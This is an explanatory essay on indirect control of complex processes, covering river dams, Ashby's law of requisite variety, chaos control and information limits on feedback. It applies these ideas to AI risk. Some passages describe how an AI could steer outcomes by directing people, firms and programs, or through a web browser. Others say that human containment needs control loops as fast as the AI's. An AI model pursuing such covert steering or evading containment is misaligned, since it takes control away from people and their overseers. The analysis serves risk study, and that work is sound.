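# Indirect control of complex processes by advanced AI

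## What it means to control a process indirectly

To control a process indirectly is to steer it towards a chosen result without determining each step, as a shepherd does with a flock and a central bank tries to do with prices. The theory comes mainly from control engineering and from cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s and 1950s as the study of regulation in machines, organisms and societies. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because an AI system might not need to run every detail of a power grid, a market or a firm to decide where it ends up.

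The upper Mississippi illustrates the parts of indirect control. Between Minneapolis and St Louis, 27 dams divide about 1,050 kilometres of river into pools, which the Army Corps of Engineers keeps deep enough for barges (the dams serve navigation, not flood control). *River Forecasting* (Eyden, 2008) describes the daily routine. At five or six in the morning, Corps staff report the current gate settings to the National Weather Service. The agencies then exchange rain forecasts and tributary readings, model each pool for the next 24 hours, and send every dam an instruction, such as to open one kind of gate by three feet and another by one. The work is usually done by ten or eleven, and the river then flows without further attention. One person at each dam carries a phone around the clock. If a storm pushes the pool past its limit, that person resets the gates and calls the dams downstream.

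The pool is the *process*, which rises and falls whether or not anyone acts. The Corps is the *controller*. Its *target* is a band of water levels, six inches wide in one district and 0.4 feet in another. Storms, wind and ice are *disturbances*, events the controller did not choose that push the pool away from the target. The gauges are *sensors*, which measure the state of the process, and the gates are *actuators*, which the controller uses to act on it.

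Indirect control works only within a certain range of conditions. In Pool 25, the Corps holds the level at a gauge halfway up the pool between 434.0 and 435.75 feet above sea level for flows of up to 95,000 cubic feet per second (Wlosinski, 1996, *Pool 25*). As the flow grows, operators raise the gates, which lowers the water just above the dam while the level in the middle of the pool stays steady. But they can lower the water at the dam only so far without spoiling the shipping channel. In a flood, they lift the gates out of the water and no longer control the level. Even in ordinary seasons, control is imperfect. *Analysis of water level management on the upper Mississippi River (1980–1990)* (1995) found that levels at 25 dams were within their target windows 72.5% of the time. Most misses were small, since widening the windows by half a foot on each side raises the figure to 99%.

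### Plans and feedback

The Corps practises *feedback* control, also called closed-loop control, in which staff choose each action based on what the river has just done. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control-engineering textbook, treats a loop of sensing, computation and actuation as central to the subject. *Open-loop* control omits the sensing, as with a garden sprinkler on a timer that runs at six o'clock whether or not it is raining.

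Lanari, in *Control basics I*, a set of lecture slides, works out what the omission costs. Suppose a controller wants to push a mass on a spring to position $p_{des}$. Once the motion has died away, the mass sits at $p = (f_c + f_d)/k$, where $k$ is the stiffness of the spring, $f_c$ the controller's force and $f_d$ a disturbing force. The controller knows neither $k$ nor $f_d$ exactly, so it computes its push from estimates $k^*$ and $f_d^*$. The error that remains is

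$$p_{des} - p = \frac{(k - k^*)\,p_{des} + f_d^* - f_d}{k}$$

The error is zero when the estimates are perfect and grows as they get worse. If the true stiffness is 10, the estimate is 12 and the target is 1, then (with the disturbance guessed correctly) the mass comes to rest at 1.2, and no later step of the plan corrects it. If the controller also measures the mass's position and adds a force of $K$ times the error, the numerator of the error stays the same but the denominator becomes $k + K$. With $K = 90$, the error shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, even though the stiffness estimate is no better.

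Observation can replace much of the knowledge that a plan would need, so feedback is especially important for processes that nobody fully understands. But bad feedback can make a stable process unstable, and all feedback carries sensor noise into the process. Many controllers combine feedback with a plan made in advance. The Army Corps of Engineers' *Operating across the seasons* describes how the Corps lowers its Oregon reservoirs along a curve drawn in advance to make room for winter floods, then adjusts releases using gauges downstream, where water from the dams meets runoff that no dam holds back.

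### Three forms of indirectness

Control becomes indirect when the controller leaves most of the steps to something else.

An indirect controller may correct a process that runs itself. The Mississippi moves its own water, and the staff who manage it only adjust how much leaves each pool. A water control chief on the river told Eyden that his staff try to match its natural flow rather than modify it, so that as much water leaves each pool as enters it.

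An AI may also act on a few parts of a process and rely on their effect on the rest, as sheepdogs do. *Shepherding control and herdability in complex multiagent systems* (2023) models herders that must drive a scattered group into a goal region. Members of the group move away from nearby herders. Each herder can detect only the members within a fixed radius and uses a simple local rule to choose which one to chase. Nearby herders end up dividing the work, although none can detect the whole group. *Preliminary results on the herdability of complex multiagent systems via local information* (2023) examines the smallest number of herders that can steer a given group. Both papers model moving points, and a crowd of people who can work out the herders' goal is a harder case.

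Finally, a controller can work through other agents. *Steering systems* (2023), an essay on AI risk, imagines a person alone in a room with an internet connection and an instruction to get a house built. The person takes a remote programming job and pays builders out of the salary. tsvibt (2022) calls this "transmission", in which X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. It can fail because Y may misread or ignore the instruction.

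The Mississippi routine combines all three. The water moves by itself, the gates affect its flow at 27 places, and the district office adjusts the gates through dam operators.

### Control and influence

Controlling a process means bringing it to a target despite many different disturbances. Merely affecting the outcome is not enough, since almost anything can do that. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) drew a similar distinction between causation and control by contrasting ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does, but cannot correct its path if the wind gusts after firing. A drone pilot can correct for wind during the flight, and Dennett stressed that doing so depends on current information about the effects of every push on the joystick.

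Feedback alone does not guarantee control. For example, engineers compute Lake Ontario's outflow every Thursday, and the dam operators usually apply the new rate on Saturday morning. Yet the International Joint Commission says in *Regulation* that its board can "at best" influence the lake's level, because natural inflows vary far more widely than the outflows the board can set. During the 2017 floods, an official made a similar point to BTPM (2017), a public broadcaster in western New York. He recalled that extra releases in 1993 had lowered the lake by about an inch over three weeks and interrupted shipping two days a week.

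The same board has much more control over a smaller lake. To help owners get their boats out of Lake St Louis, near Montreal, at low water, it raised the outflow from Lake Ontario by up to 500 cubic metres per second for about 36 hours. Canadian Boating's *IJC raises St Lawrence level for boaters* gives an expected rise of about 15 centimetres in Lake St Louis. The same volume spread over Lake Ontario's roughly 19,000 square kilometres would be about three millimetres deep. With the same gates, the board comes close to controlling Lake St Louis but only influences Lake Ontario. Asking whether someone "has control" therefore makes little sense without specifying what they control and against which disturbances.

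Control also requires that the controller can choose the outcome. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of end states from a broad range of starting points, despite perturbations. This definition captures the robustness of control, but it doesn't require that anyone choose the end state. For example, rain falling anywhere in the Mississippi basin tends towards the sea despite most obstacles, though nobody is steering it there. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) includes this choice in his account of control. Whatever the disturbance, a controller that picks outcome *a* gets *a*, and one that picks *b* instead gets *b*. A test for control should therefore vary both the disturbances and the target.

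A viral rumour mostly fails it. Suppose someone posts a false report that a bank is insolvent. The post may start a run on the bank, or an early denial may kill it, or nobody may care. The author's effect could be enormous, but it depends on who happens to repeat the story, and the author could not as easily have produced some other result. That is influence. It moves towards control if the author watches the reaction, posts again when interest fades, answers each denial, and would have got the run on a quiet day as well as a nervous one. (Anyone who studies only the rumours that spread will overrate their authors, since the failures are out of sight.)

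A central bank is a stronger example of control. It sets a short-term interest rate several times a year, watches inflation, and works through lenders, firms and households that it does not command. After a mild recession or a moderate swing in oil prices, it can plausibly bring inflation back near 2%, and it could probably have achieved roughly 3% if that had been its target. In 2021 and 2022, inflation in the United States and the euro area ran far above target for many months, so during that period the banks had at most influence over inflation in the face of such large shocks. Inflation also sometimes returns to normal unaided, so a good record does not prove control without some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Central banks probably have control within a range, as in Pool 25.

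### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety gives one reason why such ranges end. "Variety" here is the number of distinct possibilities. In a table of outcomes, each row is a disturbance and each column is a response. The controller sees the disturbance and picks one response. Ashby assumed that no column contains the same outcome twice, so different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same.

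In this example, storms can raise a pool by 1 to 12 inches, in whole inches, and a gate has three settings, which draw off 0, 1 or 2 inches. The table cells give the final rise, and bold type marks one best set of choices.

| Storm adds (inches) | Draw off 0 | Draw off 1 | Draw off 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | **1** | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** |
| 4 | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | **4** | 3 |
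| 6 | 6 | 5 | **4** |
| 7 | **7** | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | **7** | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | **7** |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 8 |
| 11 | 11 | **10** | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 11 | **10** |

Four different levels remain, and no other choice of settings leaves fewer. To keep the outcome the same from one row to the next, the controller has to switch columns, because no column repeats an outcome. After three rows it has used every column, so the fourth row forces a new outcome. In general, $r$ disturbances and $c$ responses leave at least $r/c$ outcomes. The gate would need twelve settings to hold this pool at a single level in every storm.

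In logarithms, the law is that the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. Here that is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. This minimum holds however likely each disturbance is. Ashby also proved a version for entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of average uncertainty, in which the probabilities matter. If the twelve storms are equally likely, at least 2 bits of uncertainty about the final level remain. If a few storms are much more common than the rest, the minimum entropy can be lower, although at least four levels are still possible.

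The law sets a minimum number of distinct outcomes but doesn't guarantee that a controller can reach it, since even a thousand responses don't help if they are all useless. The law's condition also fails in many real processes, usually to the controller's advantage. If every outcome appears $k$ times in each column, the minimum drops to $r/(kc)$. With twelve disturbances, three responses and $k = 4$, that is a single outcome. Indirect control is easiest when a process absorbs most disturbances by itself, because the controller then has little to do. Lake Ontario is at the other extreme. Its inflows vary over a wider range than its possible outflows, and the difference changes the lake's level.

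Ashby wrote that, by his law of requisite variety, Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, although people commonly called his control total. He left this claim to be tested later. Ashby's account of control suggests how a ruler can still decide a great deal. If a controller has a perfect regulator that obeys it, the regulator needs enough variety to meet every disturbance, but the controller needs only enough to specify the target. A ruler's subordinates can therefore supply the variety needed to meet disturbances.

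That division of labour is why indirect control matters for AI risk. An AI system that could set the targets of capable, obedient people, firms and programs might gain decisive influence over an outcome without seizing anything or doing the work itself. *Steering systems* describes a system that can initially act only through a web browser, and argues that steering ability slightly beyond the human level could be enough for catastrophe. The argument rests on an intuition that the world is easy to rearrange, which the essay acknowledges may be the real point of disagreement. Ashby's law gives some reason for doubt, because people who resist are also disturbances, and each new form of resistance they invent may require a new response. But the system could hire others to supply much of the variety it lacked, and deciding one important outcome probably takes far less variety than managing everything.

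## Steering what cannot be predicted

A controller with a suitable response to every disturbance still has to choose the right one, which seems to require forecasting what each response will do. In a *chaotic* process, nothing happens at random, but small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so long forecasts fail however good the forecaster is. The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average rate at which these differences grow. If control needs long forecasts, chaos limits every controller, including an AI system far more intelligent than any person.

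### The argument from chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence could do practically anything. They imagine a system with unlimited computing power and memory that only the laws of physics constrain, since any limit on it would also apply to weaker systems. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a chaotic process, uncertainty grows exponentially. There is always some uncertainty at the start, because instruments have finite precision and quantum effects blur the smallest scales.
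2. Reliable forecasts of the process therefore fail after a limited time. For the weather, Heninger and Johnson put the limit at about ten days, after which simulations do worse than historical averages.
3. Planning relies on forecasts, so it fails too.
4. Even unlimited intelligence therefore meets a ceiling on tasks that depend on the process.

To show how low such a ceiling can be, Heninger (2023) worked through a simplified game of pinball. A ball moves without friction among three round discs, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the next. Suppose the player's aim is slightly off to one side. When the ball hits a disc, the curved surface turns the error in position into an error in direction, which then widens as the ball crosses the gap. If $R$ is the radius of a disc, $L$ the gap between discs and $\delta_0$ the initial error, then the error after $N$ bounces is

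$$\delta_N \geq \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N \delta_0 = 5^N\,\delta_0$$

An initial error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows about 244 million times in 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball aimed at the centre of the next disc might miss it. Equipment that aims to within a thousandth of a millimetre can keep the ball among the discs for about six bounces, and equipment ten thousand times more accurate adds only about six more. Heninger concluded that no intelligence could keep the ball among the discs for more than 12 bounces.

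The claim about forecasts is sound, although chaotic processes can be forecast further ahead than one might expect. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems with few variables. The best methods stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time is how long a small error typically takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Over 24 Lyapunov times, an error grows by a factor of roughly 26 billion, so forecasts that long probably need nearly perfect data. *How chaotic is chaos?*, a critique of accuracy claims in this field, treats accurate forecasts beyond one Lyapunov time as dubious. That seems too strict, because an error of one part in a million takes about 14 Lyapunov times to grow as large as the quantity being measured. However, few processes outside a computer can be measured that precisely.

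For some fluids, the limit on prediction may be even stricter. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* recounts the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's suggestion that forecasts of flows with motion on many scales fail within a finite time, however small the initial error. In Heninger's pinball game, by contrast, each fivefold improvement in aim makes one more bounce predictable, until quantum effects prevent further gains.

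Heninger and Johnson grant that the statistics of a chaotic process are often predictable when its exact path is not, though in some processes the statistics also change unpredictably. A controller that targets an average may need only the statistics. Heninger and Johnson therefore don't claim that chaos makes intelligence useless. Ganguly (2025) later described the limit more generally, presenting finite prediction horizons and the incompleteness of formal logic as strict bounds on algorithmic intelligence. Both versions need the third step, about planning, to show that failed forecasts imply failed control, and critics attacked that step.

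### Why failed forecasts do not rule out control

The essayist Gwern Branwen and other critics accepted Heninger's mathematics but rejected his conclusion. As Heninger himself described, professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. They never need to know where the ball would be after 12 bounces, so we can't infer from the 12-bounce limit how many points they can score.

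Heninger drew the opposite lesson from the same players. He reasoned that if they improve by avoiding chaos, then chaos does limit their skill. The two sides seem to mean different things by a ceiling on skill. Chaos limits a player who has to keep the ball bouncing untouched among the discs, but a player whose task is to score points can avoid it.

Heninger and Johnson concede much of this in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), of which they are the primary authors. It accepts that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table, and that engineers can sometimes remove or control the chaos in a process. It also rejects Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's stronger conclusion that people helped by narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often an AI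 could get around chaos in tasks that matter.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* also objects that the original argument would imply that people can't plan either, since they too live among chaotic processes. To show that an AI would do little better than people, one would have to show that people have already found most of the world's usable regularities and that nobody could avoid or alter the chaotic processes that remain. That would be very hard to show. But the reply doesn't establish how much regularity is left to find, so it leaves open how much better than people an AI could do.

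The argument from chaos is strongest against stories in which an AI uses open-loop control, meaning that it acts once and can't adjust to what happens next. AI Impacts describes one in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events that leads to factories that kill everyone. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless. An AI that could observe the results and speak again would face a much smaller obstacle.

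AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) says that to control a chaotic process, a controller must be able to apply inputs of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and must do so faster than the Lyapunov time. It may or may not be possible to meet this condition for a human brain. The controller still needs forecasts, but they only have to reach as far as the next correction. For example, a pinball player only has to predict the ball's path for a fraction of a second to catch it.

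### Small corrections to a chaotic process

Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a process. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, observed that a chaotic process contains infinitely many repeating patterns, all of them unstable. The process passes close to each pattern from time to time but never settles into it. Their method, now known as OGY, is to choose one pattern, wait until the process comes near it, and make small changes that keep it there.

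The logistic map shows how this works. It is a rule for computing the next value of a number $x$ between 0 and 1 from its present value:

$$x' = r\,x\,(1-x)$$

The controller acts on the map by changing the parameter $r$. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) explains the method with $r = 3.8$. The version here uses $r = 3.9$, where the map is also chaotic, and the controller can change $r$ by at most 0.1 in either direction.

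1. Find a state to hold. The simplest is the fixed point, where $x' = x$. This gives $x^* = 1 - 1/r = 0.7436$.
2. Find how quickly errors grow there. The slope of the map at the fixed point is $r(1-2x^*) = -1.9$, so a small deviation nearly doubles at each step and switches sides.
3. Find what the lever does. Near the fixed point, raising $r$ by a small amount $\Delta r$ raises the next value by $x^*(1-x^*)\,\Delta r$, or about $0.1907\,\Delta r$.
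4. Choose the change in $r$ that cancels the error. If the present deviation is $d = x - x^*$, the next one will be about $-1.9d + 0.1907\,\Delta r$. Setting this to zero gives

$$\Delta r = \frac{1.9}{0.1907}\,d \approx 9.97\,d$$

5. Wait. A limit of 0.1 on $\Delta r$ can cancel only deviations of up to about 0.01. Whenever $x$ is further away than that, leave $r$ at 3.9 and let the map run.

Suppose the map's value reaches 0.7500, which is 0.0064 above the fixed point and close enough to correct. The table compares what happens with and without the corrections.

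| Step | $x$ without control | $x$ with control | Change in $r$ chosen at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | +0.0639 |
| 1 | 0.7313 | 0.7432 | −0.0036 |
| 2 | 0.7664 | 0.7436 | −0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.6981 | 0.7436 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.7436 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.5709 | 0.7436 | almost 0 |
| 6 | 0.9554 | 0.7436 | almost 0 |
| 7 | 0.1662 | 0.7436 | almost 0 |

The largest correction changes $r$ by less than 2%, and after two steps the corrections are close to zero. The controller never forecasts more than one step ahead. Predicting where the uncontrolled map will be after 50 steps would require an extremely precise starting value, but with the controller running, we can predict that $x$ will be 0.7436.

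The main drawback is the wait for the process to enter the controller's window. The window is about 0.02 wide, so if the map's values were spread evenly over its range, one would land in the window roughly once in 45 steps. Boccaletti and colleagues show that, for maps of this kind, the average wait is inversely proportional to the largest change the controller can make, so the wait would be about ten times as long with a limit of 0.01 as with a limit of 0.1. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) found a way to shorten the wait by applying small perturbations earlier, which grow and carry the process quickly to the target. The method worked even with some noise.

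Noise also limits how long control lasts. Each correction cancels the deviation the controller measures, but a new random kick arrives with the next step. If every kick is well below 0.01, the map stays in the window indefinitely. A rare larger kick throws it out, and the controller has to wait for it to return. If large kicks are frequent, the method is useless. In simulations of another chaotic map, Ott and colleagues saw long quiet periods near the fixed point with occasional bursts of chaos, and the bursts became rarer as the noise fell.

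The controller can estimate the fixed point, the slope and the effect of the lever from a record of one measured variable, without knowing the equations. This matters for AI because machines are good at learning such patterns from data. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues listed laboratory demonstrations of chaos control with a vibrating magnetic ribbon, lasers, a chemical reaction and heart tissue. But they described the control of patterns spread over space as an open question, and turbulence and weather are processes of that kind.

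Ott and colleagues argued that chaos can be a great advantage where their method is practical. If a process repeats one stable pattern, small changes can only alter that pattern slightly. A chaotic process contains many patterns, and a controller can switch between them by adjusting the same parameter. At $r = 3.8$, for instance, the controller could hold the logistic map at its fixed point, then stop intervening and later hold it in an alternation between 0.3737 and 0.8894.

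### Trading speed, foresight and force

Branwen claimed more generally that quick reactions, good forecasts and strong actions can partly replace one another. The logistic map supports this. A controller that can change $r$ by 0.1 on every step can cancel a deviation of 0.01. If it reacts one step late, the deviation will have nearly doubled, so the controller must either be able to change $r$ by about twice as much or start with a deviation about half as large.

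A controller that is too slow to react to a process can still steer it by forecasting. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapts the OGY method to processes that run as fast as the equipment controlling them, or faster. The controller computes each correction one or more cycles before applying it, which leaves time to measure and respond. In the logistic map, a controller that measures a deviation $d$ now can prepare for a deviation of $-1.9d$ at the next step. Any measurement error grows by the same factor, so each extra step of lead time requires a more accurate measurement.

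Speed can also make up for a lack of foresight. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a rod hanging from another rod, whose swings can be chaotic. Rapid vibration can hold it upright without any forecast of where it would otherwise have swung, and without responding to the pendulum's position.

None of this makes long forecasts worthless, and economists have examined how much they are worth. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, ask what someone who can keep adjusting gains from seeing far ahead. In their model, a decision-maker picks a level $X$ in each period, such as a firm's output. The best level, $\theta$, changes over time for reasons outside the decision-maker's control. The loss in each period is

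$$\tfrac{1}{2}(X_{\text{new}} - \theta)^2 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}(X_{\text{new}} - X_{\text{old}})^2$$

The first term penalises being in the wrong place, and the second penalises moving, with $\alpha$ setting how heavily moving is penalised. In each period the decision-maker also receives new forecasts of every future $\theta$, and the accuracy of near and distant forecasts can vary separately.

If moving is free, the decision-maker needs only a good forecast of the coming period. If it is costly, early warning helps because gradual change costs less. Moving ten units in one jump costs $50\alpha$, whereas moving one unit in each of ten periods costs $5\alpha$ in total. But Millner and Heyen found that short-run accuracy can matter much more than long-run accuracy, even when adjustment costs and long-run uncertainty are large and the decision-maker cares a great deal about the future. This is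 because forecasts of distant periods improve as those periods approach.

The result supports the critics, but it shows only that short forecasts *can* matter more, and only for people who can adjust repeatedly. Millner and Heyen note that some decisions are one-off choices with a fixed delay before the outcome, as when a farmer plants a crop, and that forecasts reaching as far as the harvest do help there. The model also leaves out any mistake that prevents further adjustment. An AI that had only one chance to act, or that people would shut down after a first failure, would be more like the farmer than the firm.

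### What chaos still prevents

Chaos rules out steering a process for months with a single well-placed push and no further intervention. In *The other butterfly effect*, the mathematician Cook argues that even sensitive systems are sensitive only in particular ways and circumstances, and that a butterfly's wings usually have no effect. Taken literally, this is too strong for a chaotic process, in which almost any nudge eventually changes the details. But those changes are of no use to a controller that can't predict which way they will go.

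Controlling a chaotic process therefore requires continued access to it. Suppose the controller has brought the logistic map to within a millionth of its fixed point and then loses the ability to change $r$. The deviation grows by a factor of 1.9 at each step and leaves the window within 15 steps, after which the map behaves chaotically again. AI Impacts similarly notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their inputs daily. Cutting off a controller's access can end its control quickly if the process is fast, although it doesn't undo harm already done.

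Small corrections also work only near states that the process already visits and could almost hold by itself. To keep the logistic map at 0.5 instead of 0.7436, a controller would have to lower $r$ from 3.9 to 2, which is 19 times the change allowed in the example. A weak controller can select among a process's existing patterns, but imposing a new one takes much more force. Boccaletti and colleagues point out that small changes cannot control some fixed points, because the available parameter hardly moves the process in the direction in which errors grow. Greater intelligence would not make that parameter more effective, though an intelligent controller might look for a different one.

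Finally, other controllers may oppose the first. Suppose a rival can also change $r$ by up to 0.1, and acts just after the first controller does. When the first controller raises $r$ by 0.0639 to correct a value of 0.7500, the rival lowers it by the same amount. The map then moves to 0.7313, which is outside the window, and the first controller has to start waiting again. The rival only has to see the change and reverse it in time. It doesn't need a long forecast or any knowledge of what the first controller wants. It could also randomise some of its actions, which would make them impossible to forecast however intelligent the first controller was. A slower rival might never cancel anything, so people who hope to contain an AI in this way would need control loops at least as fast as the AI's, probably with the help of machines.

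## How much a controller must know and how often it must act

In the logistic-map example, the controller measured and corrected the process at every step. It could have succeeded with cruder or fewer measurements. Information theory and control engineering provide limits on how crude or infrequent a controller's measurements can be.

### What a bit of information buys

A controller that reliably brings a process to one state reduces its entropy, because the end state becomes predictable even if the starting state was not. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much feedback can add to this reduction:

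$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \leq \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the entropy that a feedback controller removes. The first term on the right is the most entropy that any open-loop action could remove. The second is the *mutual information* between the starting state $X$ and the controller's action $C$, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each bit of measurement therefore adds at most one bit of predictability.

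The smallest example is a switch that is equally likely to be up or down, which is one bit of uncertainty, and a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't sense the switch's position, flipping it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. With a perfect sensor, the controller can flip the switch only when it is down, so the switch always finishes in the up position and one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* also covers a faulty sensor. If the sensor gives the wrong reading 10% of the time, the switch finishes in the wrong position 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty has fallen by 0.53 bits, exactly the amount of information the sensor supplied.

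A more effective action can replace information about the system's state. If the controller could push the switch up regardless of its current position, it would remove the full bit of uncertainty without observing the switch, and the open-loop term would be one bit instead of zero. A funnel similarly reduces uncertainty about where falling grain will land without sensing the grain's position.

The bound holds because a controller that has measured the process and chosen an action is in the same position as a blind controller facing a narrower range of possible states. Its action can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ of the uncertainty left after the measurement, so the total reduction is at most this amount plus the uncertainty the measurement removed. This argument requires the open-loop term to be the maximum over every possible starting distribution, including the narrow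 ones that measurements produce.

The bound applies to a single action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes explicit. A controller that acts repeatedly can gather new information each time, so it can achieve a lot over many steps even with a poor sensor.

### Whether control requires a model

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, have used the bound in reverse. If a system makes its surroundings more predictable than any blind action could, its actions must carry information about those surroundings. In principle, an observer could infer this about an unfamiliar AI system from its results, without examining its internals.

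The inference can be weak. For example, suppose a display shows one of eight three-digit binary codes at random. The controller names a code, and the display resets to 000 if the code matches and stays the same otherwise. A controller that sees the first two digits and always guesses 1 for the third cuts the uncertainty from 3 bits to about 1.55, a reduction of 1.45 bits. But a controller that sees nothing can remove a whole bit if the display is equally likely to show 000 or the code it guesses. The bound subtracts that bit from the reduction, so it guarantees only that the controller used at least 0.45 bits, when it actually used two.

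It also doesn't follow that the system has a model of the world or a goal. A thermostat's switch carries information about a room's temperature, but few people would call that a world model. Entropy measures predictability rather than success. If the sensor in the first example is always wrong, the controller puts the switch down every time when it was supposed to put it up, and the entropy still falls to zero. Some later work in agent foundations replaces entropy with distance from a chosen goal, which deals with this problem but adds a correction term to the bound.

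In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning the two share a structure. If so, any AI system that controlled an economy well would have to contain something like a copy of that economy.

Conant and Ashby proved something much narrower. Their regulator observes the disturbance and succeeds by making the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* shows that the simplest regulator of this kind always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. A lookup table meets that condition, and in some cases so does doing nothing. One critic gave the example of streets that tend to fill with rubbish, where a regulator that never intervenes could count as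 good because it makes the outcome very predictable.

John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the 1970 paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. In his repaired version, the regulator has to store information about a system before it learns which task it will face. If the possible tasks are varied enough that every difference in the system matters, an optimal regulator must keep everything it could learn about the system. That stored information is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. But the result applies to an optimal regulator with many possible tasks, and a dam operator who only has to keep one pool level needs to know far less.

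Critics also point out that a thermostat measures only the outcome, the room's temperature, and not the weather that disturbs it. Defenders of the theorem reply that one can split time into steps and treat each earlier temperature as part of what the regulator observes. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, but they recover part of the original intuition by considering how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates successfully. None of this supports the reassuring idea that an AI system without a rich model of the world couldn't control much of it.

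### The data-rate theorem

If deviations from the target grow by a factor $a$ at each step, the controller needs a steady supply of information to keep up. The *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum for a linear process, in which doubling a deviation doubles its effect on the next step. The controller can stabilise the process only if it receives more than $\log_2 a$ bits per step. When deviations can grow in several independent directions, the minimum is the sum over the directions in which they grow:

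$$R > \sum_{|a_i|>1} \log_2 |a_i|$$

A process with a growth factor of 1.9 needs about 0.93 bits per step. One with growth factors of 1.9, 1.2 and 0.5 needs about 1.19 bits, and the factor of 0.5 adds nothing because those deviations shrink by themselves. Nair, Evans and colleagues (2004) observe in *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization* that several groups reached the same minimum from different assumptions. This minimum depends only on the process, not on how the controller encodes its measurements.

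The reason is easiest to see with one direction of growth. If the controller knows only that the deviation lies in a range of width $w$, one step later the range is $aw$ wide. A message with $M$ possible values lets the controller identify which of $M$ equal slices contains the deviation. Each slice is $aw/M$ wide, so the uncertainty shrinks only if $M$ is greater than $a$. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2021) proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient, even when random kicks disturb the process at every step.

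With a growth factor of 1.9, one yes-or-no answer per step is therefore enough, but only just. If each kick can land anywhere in a range of width $b$, the range of possible deviations settles at

$$w = \frac{b}{1 - a/M}$$

The range of the deviation is 20 times that of a single kick with two possible messages, 1.9 times with four, and 1.1 times with 16. The theorem gives the minimum number of possible messages needed to keep the deviation bounded at all, and useful accuracy requires a few more.

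A controller would need only about 930 bits per second, less than a phone call uses, to stabilize a process with a thousand directions in which deviations nearly doubled every second. Bandwidth will therefore rarely limit a well-connected AI system. A more likely obstacle is that nobody measures the deviation that matters, and more data about other things can't make up for that.

### How long a controller can wait

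A controller doesn't have to act at every step. Suppose it measures the process with error $e$ and corrects it as well as that measurement allows, leaving a deviation of about $e$. If deviations grow at a rate $L$, then after time $t$ the deviation is $e \exp(Lt)$. The controller must act again before this reaches the largest deviation it can tolerate, $D$. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives

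$$T = \frac{1}{L}\ln\frac{D}{e}$$

With growth by a factor of 1.9 per step, $L$ is $\ln 1.9$, or about 0.64. If the measurement error is 0.000001 and the tolerated deviation is 0.01, then $T$ is about 14 steps. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only about 11 steps. Halving $L$ would double the wait, so a controller that can slow a process down often gains more than one that measures it better.

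Waiting longer between corrections doesn't reduce the total information a controller needs, because rarer corrections have to be more precise. To reduce a deviation from 0.01 to 0.000001, the controller has to locate the process to one part in 10,000, which takes about 13.3 bits. Spread over 14.3 steps, that is 0.93 bits per step, the same minimum as in the data-rate theorem.

The formula also leaves out disturbances between corrections. If a disturbance of up to 0.0001 occurs at every step, in the worst case the deviation reaches 0.01 after about seven steps, even if the last measurement was perfect. Beyond a certain point, more precise measurements therefore don't lengthen the time a controller can wait between corrections.

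A controller can wait much longer between actions if the process doesn't amplify deviations. In a random walk, kicks accumulate but don't grow, so the typical deviation increases with the square root of time. If the controller can tolerate ten times the deviation, it can wait about a hundred times as long. When deviations grow by a factor of 1.9 per step, the same extra tolerance lets it wait fewer than four additional steps. In a stable process, deviations die away, and the controller may only need to act after an unusually large kick or when someone changes the target.

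### Acting on a timer or on a trigger

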